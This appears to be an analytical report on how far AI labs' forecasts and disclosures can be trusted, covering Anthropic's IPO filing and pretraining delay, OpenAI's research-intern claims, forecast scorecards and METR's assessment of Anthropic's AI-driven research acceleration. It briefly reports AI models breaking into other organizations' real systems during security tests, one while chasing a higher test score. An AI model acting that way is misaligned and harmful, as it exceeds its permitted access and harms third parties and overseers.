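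Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The filing mentions some of these risks, including misuse of biology on the scale of terrorism and a concentration of wealth and power, but a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they might lose money.

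The filing is more useful about the past. It disclosed that four Anthropic models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. It also acknowledged that the company, though known for publicly predicting rapid AI progress, had been too cautious in forecasting how much computing it would need. The earlier example suggests a possible reason. Ordering too much computing can ruin a company, while ordering too little only slows it down.

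### Did OpenAI hold back its economists' findings?

In December 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. They said this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham told colleagues in a farewell message that there was a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

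OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope and that its economists still published rigorous work. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. According to a Particle News summary of the report, the team reported to the chief global affairs officer.

If the four sources are right, this was selective publication. It would resemble what Noll complained about in AT&T's market research, except that here the public would miss the bad news. Kwon's memo does not settle whether the sources are right, because a company can widen a team's work for good reasons and still end up publishing fewer unwelcome results. The reporting line is concerning because a global affairs department exists to deal with governments, which are the readers most likely to act on a study of job losses.

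The allegation is still hard to test without knowing which studies OpenAI held back and whether they were any good. Researchers who leave over a dispute also tend to remember their own side of it best. Cunningham's next job at least fits his complaint. He went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where he works on measuring AI abilities and modeling how AI might improve itself, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

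A lab could hold back such findings and still forecast rapid progress. It can tell investors that AI will soon do most office work while publishing little about what happens to the office workers. Both choices suit their audiences, and a reader who saw only the investor material or only the published research would not notice the mismatch.

### Are the warnings advertising?

A lab that warns that its model is dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon start improving itself and suggested a global arrangement for slowing down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," and said he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). An analysis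 from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position.

Amodei partly agrees that caution benefits a lab. In the November essay he says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that he has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Both sides accept that a reputation for safety is valuable. They disagree about what Anthropic does when safety would hurt the company more than the reputation benefits it.

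Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Its most visible sacrifice followed a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic made this large sacrifice to keep limits on how people use its models, so it is little evidence of whether the company believes its own forecasts. Looking at the wider record, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts near-term losses to do the right thing.

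A sacrifice is evidence that a lab believes its own warnings only if a lab that didn't believe them would have refused to make it. Suppose a pause costs a lab $1 billion in sales. If the pause also earns $1.5 billion worth of goodwill from recruits, customers and legislators, a cynical lab would pause too. If the goodwill is worth only $500 million, only a lab that cared about something besides profit would pause.

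OpenAI also stopped training for a time in 2026, after its AI broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company might stop after a breach like that regardless of what it expected of future models. Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether such expectations affect a lab's decisions because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it.

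### Six weeks, or two to three days?

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

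Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, though this may have been because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend. If shareholders did welcome the delay, it is weak evidence that the company made a sacrifice.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long a six-week delay in Anthropic's pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the model slightly understated the effect. The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

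Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would arrive.

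| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | 126 days |

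The two columns come from the same model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also wants AI companies to stop this research as soon as possible, and a low estimate supports the case that Anthropic's delay is inadequate. But he called the 14-day wait "non-negligible". Häggström (2026) was less kind in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

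The estimate of two to three days is for how long the late release postpones dangerous AI. The advertising argument depends on what Anthropic loses, and a late model could lose the company a great many customers even if the postponement is that short. Amodei said the delay was for security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those might be useful even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time. But he had written in his September essay of gaining "even an extra year or two", and nothing Anthropic has done alone has gained close to that much time.

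Its other measures seem to have disrupted its business more. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from its core teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. A company that wanted only publicity could have chosen less disruptive measures. Anthropic's leaders therefore probably take the dangers seriously, though they could still be wrong about when those dangers will arrive.

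Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company acted alone in delaying its own model by six weeks. Either the prospectus understated what Anthropic would do for safety, or the company did not consider so short a delay to be slowing down.

How much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks depends on what it would have done otherwise, and an outsider would need its original training schedule to work that out. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers to refine them, as it might have done without a pause. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI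 employee, had already told Fortune (2026), after earlier slowdowns at Anthropic, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

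## How accurate have the AI labs' forecasts been?

Since the start of 2025, leaders of AI labs have often expected too much too soon. Outside forecasters mostly underestimated progress, and on several measures their errors were larger. But OpenAI's forecast about scientific discoveries in 2026 turned out to be far too cautious.

### Eight forecasts and who judged them

The table below covers eight forecasts with deadlines in 2025 or later. Three of the verdicts come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known AI predictions against published evidence. The table's entries on Sam Altman and Elon Musk use the website's short summaries of their predictions. The mathematical results come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares AI forecasts with what happened.

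| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Musk, xAI: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025: in three to six months, "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
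| Amodei, March 2025: in 12 months, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Over 90 percent at Anthropic, six months after the deadline | Anthropic, for its own code |
| Altman, October 2025: it is "plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2025: AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Far too low | No formal judge; Todd describes the results |
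| OpenAI, December 2025: AI "begins unlocking breakthroughs in scientific discovery" | 2026 | Correct, at least in mathematics | No formal judge; Todd describes the results |
| Altman, October 2025: "a true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open | OpenAI plans to define it |

By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts, and it had marked all three from lab leaders as "missed". The only correct one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, who had bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold, and less bold predictions by the same people would probably have scored better. The site also marks a forecast as "missed" whether it came true a month late or will never come true.

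Whether Amodei was right that AI would write 90 percent of code depends on whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produced, and on that reading he was clearly wrong. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant code at companies like his own, the forecast came true at most a year late, since Claude may have passed 90 percent before September. But Anthropic builds Claude and has more reason than almost anyone to use it, so its figure is a poor guide to programming elsewhere.

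OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant discoveries. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected only very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. According to Todd, in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

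Six weeks after publishing the cautious forecast, OpenAI made a bolder one in a letter about research policy to the White House's science office. Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, called 2026 "the Year of AI and Science" (Park, 2025, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*). Each forecast suited its setting. In the November post, OpenAI argued that AI at around its current level needed little new regulation, and modest expectations for the coming year helped that argument. A letter to officials who promote science is a natural place to talk about breakthroughs.

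But the post also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, which seems unlikely to reassure a regulator. OpenAI may simply have underestimated what its own models would do. If so, its inside knowledge did little to help it forecast even ten months ahead.

### Did OpenAI build a research intern?

OpenAI's goal of an AI research intern by September 2026 was a target as well as a forecast, because the company would do the work itself. When Altman announced it in October 2025, he also said "We may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). By September 2026 he was calling it a prediction, telling an audience of developers that OpenAI had said a year earlier that it would get there within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). If a company calls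 its goals predictions only after reaching them, its forecasting record will seem perfect.

The description of the intern also changed over the year. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* describes the original version as a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using a lot of computing power. In March 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a system that people could give tasks that would take a person a few days. Hvylya's *OpenAI Sets September Deadline for Its First Autonomous AI Research Intern* reported that the intern would handle small research problems "by itself".

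On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks had not changed since March, but the definition now covered only well-defined tasks done under human direction. Human interns also work under direction, so this is a reasonable use of the word, but the standard is easier than a reader of the March reports would have expected.

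Much of the evidence in the announcement concerned how heavily OpenAI's researchers used agents. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Across the research organization, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task still adds a full workday to the total.

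OpenAI acknowledged some of these problems. It said the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

Success rates are better evidence. In September OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to the more detailed figures it published in November, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35 percent of tasks of that length without human help in October, up from 13 percent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent. Rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing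 the code that serves models to users.

Tasks of four to eight hours take at most one working day, but OpenAI's definition of an intern mentions tasks of a few days, so a success rate on the shorter tasks can't simply be applied to the longer ones. If a three-day task consisted of three one-day parts, each with an independent 35 percent chance of success, the agent would complete the whole task unaided about 4 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because an agent that manages the first part may be more likely to manage the rest, and OpenAI's definition allows a person to step in between parts.

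Even on a stricter definition, OpenAI might meet its target only a little late, because the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The Information also reported in July 2026 that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks. Brown works with the models and can judge them better than most people, though he said this at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting.

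### What an independent test would have required

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". OpenAI did publish a definition and some data, which is more than BT offered when it scored its own timeline at 80 to 90 percent. But nobody outside OpenAI could have used the October 2025 announcement to prove that the company had failed.

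For its target to be testable, OpenAI would have had to specify in advance the required success rate, the kind of task, and how much human help was allowed. Suppose it had promised that agents would complete at least half of a set of three-day research tasks with no more than one human intervention each. A success rate of 35 percent would then have missed the target and 55 percent would have met it, regardless of what anyone at the company thought of the system.

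OpenAI measured success on tasks that its own researchers had chosen to give to agents. Researchers tend to hand over work they expect an agent to do well, so the figures can overstate what agents can do. The figures can also understate progress, because researchers give agents harder tasks as they improve. A fixed set of tasks, chosen beforehand by someone outside OpenAI and kept out of the models' training data, would avoid both problems.

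The set would not have to be huge. If an agent's true success rate is 35 percent, a test of 100 independent tasks will usually give a result between about 26 and 44 percent. That would be enough to show that the agent had fallen short of 50 percent, but not that it had fallen short of 40.

OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An outside test would need human experts to check at least a sample of the results. Ideally, the same experts would also grade work by human interns, without knowing whether an intern or an agent had done it. Without that comparison, "intern-level" is hard to interpret, since human interns also fail at many three-day research tasks.

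OpenAI's target for March 2028 needs a clear definition even more. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher and "define what that means", instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). A later post by Altman and Pachocki said that by March 2028 AI might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full automation. In September 2026, OpenAI again reported "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI does 40 percent of OpenAI's research by then, the company will have met one version of the target but missed another.

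### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd looked at about 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. The general public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

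Many of the outside forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also includes industry leaders, so not all of the experts are outsiders. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts as well.

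| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, who expected more than most: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
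| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
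| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Todd explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but progress stayed on the faster one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent can take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high score than it looks.

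Mathematics surprised people most. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That forecast isn't strictly wrong, because it allows for this happening in 2026, but spreading the 60 percent evenly over the 15 years gives 2026 only about 4 percent.

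An earlier study by the same institute found a similar error. In 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*), but it reached that standard in 2025. By spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact, so the gap between them and the lab leaders has probably narrowed.

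### How far can readers trust the "six to 18 months" rule?

Lab leaders' forecasts of fast progress suited companies that were raising money, but they were also more accurate than most alternative forecasts. Todd's results are good evidence that the leaders were not simply making things up to please investors.

The period is short, however, and progress during it was unusually fast, so even someone who always predicts rapid change would have looked accurate. The measures are also related, because the same improvements in AI models raised test scores, lengthened the tasks agents could do and brought in revenue. Lab leaders may have made a single correct prediction, that the faster trend would continue, which would have improved all their forecasts.

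"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers in one survey with the results at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7, so these forecasters had expected more by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later. They forecast 60 percent on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6, and were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. All three forecasts were too low, which fits Todd's conclusion, but the first missed by only 0.7 points.

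The panel members answered fixed questions with dates, while company leaders chose what to predict and when, so anyone who scores the leaders must decide which of their many statements count. Choosing Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 would make them look less accurate than choosing one that came true. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing hype from AI companies. This gave him some reason to find the hype accurate, though he is frank about his own mistakes.

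Whether a leader was only "slightly" too optimistic also depends on whether we measure the error in years or as a ratio. Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code within six months. If it took 18 months even at Anthropic, he was off by a year, but it took three times as long as he had said. Experts in 2022 expected AI to take eight years to win the Olympiad medal, and it took about three. They were off by five years, but by a slightly smaller ratio than Amodei. The researchers who expected AI to need until 2054 to solve a major problem were wrong by decades, and their error is also large as a ratio.

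Todd's rule covers claims about the next six months. OpenAI announced its planned automated researcher 29 months before the deadline. If the rule's proportions held over that period, the system would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033. There is no evidence yet that they do, and a range of nearly five years would be little help to a legislator.

Forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and employment also need separate scores. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an older forecasting tournament found that participants had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including economic ones to a lesser extent. In Todd's comparison, people underestimated revenue too, except for Todd himself, whose median forecast for the leading labs was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

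Effects on jobs have so far looked more like what cautious forecasters expected. Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, the closest in the first table to a forecast about jobs, was wrong. A lab sees its models' test scores before anyone else, but it has no such advantage in predicting how quickly an insurance company will reorganize its offices. Readers therefore have more reason to trust a lab's forecasts of what its next model will do than its forecasts about employment.

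### AI 2027, a forecast without a lab behind it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had worked at OpenAI, so the team knew something about how an AI lab operates, but they were not raising money for one.

*AI 2027* is written as a scenario, but its authors have treated it as a forecast by checking its numbers against events. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. At 75 percent, something the story puts a year away takes 16 months. Todd's rule for lab leaders implies progress at 33 to 100 percent of the speed they claimed, so *AI 2027* appears to have been somewhat more accurate than the lab leaders.

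A single figure for the pace of progress doesn't capture all of the forecasters' errors. They predicted that China's government would combine its AI projects and make computing power a priority by the middle of 2026, but this apparently had not happened. They also expected better security at the leading lab and more public attention to AI, though they think they may have chosen a poor measure of attention. They underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

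In the 2026 assessment, *AI 2027* was graded by its own authors, who removed some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies partly on their estimate of 70 to 90 percent, so his judgment is not fully independent.

The story also described the path its authors considered most likely, which was faster than some of their median forecasts. A median can be later than the most likely date because AI could easily arrive ten years after that date but not ten years before it. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. A reader who took the story as the authors' median forecast would have thought them more confident of fast progress than they were.

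The authors also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, so lab leaders could have made the same error even without a financial interest in a lab. People who know the technology well may expect everything else, such as security and government, to move at the same pace. But Kokotajlo chose to work at OpenAI, so he may have shared its leaders' outlook before he joined. The AI Futures Project also has a stake in its forecasts, because it wants companies to slow down, and that request sounds more urgent if dangerous AI is close.

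The group has since decided that its newer forecasts were too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) considered a METR report which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. They calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 percent.

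In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given even odds that by 2029 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. By November, all the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The biggest reason was METR's report. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

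## Can outsiders check what a lab says about its own progress?

METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace changed the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues so much because most AI forecasts start from a similar figure. An error in that figure shifts the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability is four years away at the pace of 2024 and early 2025. If the pace is now 1.3 times as fast, the wait falls to about three years. At twice the old pace it falls to two years, and at three times the old pace it falls to 16 months.

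Outsiders can estimate the pace of progress from the scores of released models. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On those three measures, reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

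Outsiders also can't learn much from released models about why the pace has changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, considered whether the company had simply used more computing power, in which case the jump might be temporary. The question stayed open because the author couldn't find reliable computing estimates for recent models.

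### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could answer that question because Anthropic let METR's staff see the records. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and used records of their scores instead.

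Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate, like METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, covers only well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumed distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

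The ratio also depends heavily on the earlier pace. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward. The ratio is then 1.9, but if the earlier pace was really 13.5 points, it is 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

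The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores rule out a single jump in progress with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. Someone could still have argued for that explanation using only the public models. The internal models' scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

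METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, so the 80 percent estimate is much less certain than the finding on compute.

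According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the estimate more convincing, because the evaluators weren't confirming something they already believed.

Others left out some of the uncertainty when they reported the result. According to the summary of an AP story (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and presents an average over 19 months as the pace of a single year.

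### Twelve times, eight times or twice?

People at Anthropic have reported much larger speed-ups than METR's, but they were measuring other things.

| What sped up | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own work, October 2026 | 12 times | Emoji votes in informal polls of staff |
| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic's records, compared with 2021–2024 |
| A researcher's total output | More than 2 times | METR's calculation from the code figure |
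| Growth of the benchmark index | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores |

An employee who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published its figures, all unaudited, days after filing to go public.

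METR (2026) showed in July how much an outsider could still learn from that one number. It used standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. In one of them, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher who spends half her time on code produces:

total output = √(code output × other output)

If someone's code output rises eightfold and the rest of their work stays the same, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. All the models METR tried gave a factor above 2. But METR had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before. If half of the new code is padding, the real gain in code is fourfold, and the factor for total output falls to exactly 2.

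The word "productive" is similarly ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what Anthropic meant by an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Read strictly, the claim means that the company's AI tools are as valuable to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely. If staff meant something looser, a forecaster who entered 4 into a model built for the strict meaning would get dates that were much too early.

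### Two versions of one risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of a series in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. METR received a private version. Brinsa compares what the company wrote in each version about how much AI was speeding up its research.

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
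| Could it be more than 2? | No, on a plain reading | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A speed-up of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers would have concluded from the public report that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, and from the private one that it might have.

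In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Leaving out the uncertainty looks like a bias toward reassurance. Suppose the report's authors saw a 35 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Their best guess would still be "Not yet by a factor of 2", but a legislator who read that would put the chance close to zero. The omission also suited Anthropic, because a company that may have crossed its own threshold faces questions about what it will do.

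There are more innocent explanations. The public sentence matches the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was probably too high. Whoever shortened the text for publication may have kept the conclusion and cut the qualification, as people usually do when they summarize. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might have welcomed the missing qualification.

Anthropic and METR also defined the speedup differently, which could excuse the company. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's public claim that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared the pace with the past, which also counts gains from hiring and other changes. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. On METR's figures, Anthropic's claim could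 therefore have been true even in October. The difference in definitions does not explain why the company was more open about its doubts in the version the public could not read.

Anthropic's public and private figures were nearly the same, so the gap is far smaller than the one between Exxon's internal projections and its executives' speeches. The difference became public within three months because an outsider had read both versions and was free to describe it.

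By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public text, thought the company had already crossed it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR listed the kinds of evidence redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

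Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential material to avoid helping competitors speed up their research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify. But he shared the concern about competitors and considered the missing details commercially sensitive.

This reason is believable, because a list of what slows Anthropic down, and of what no longer does, would be valuable to any competitor. People who worry about a race between labs also have grounds to want it kept secret. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and only METR and Anthropic know what the removed passages contained.

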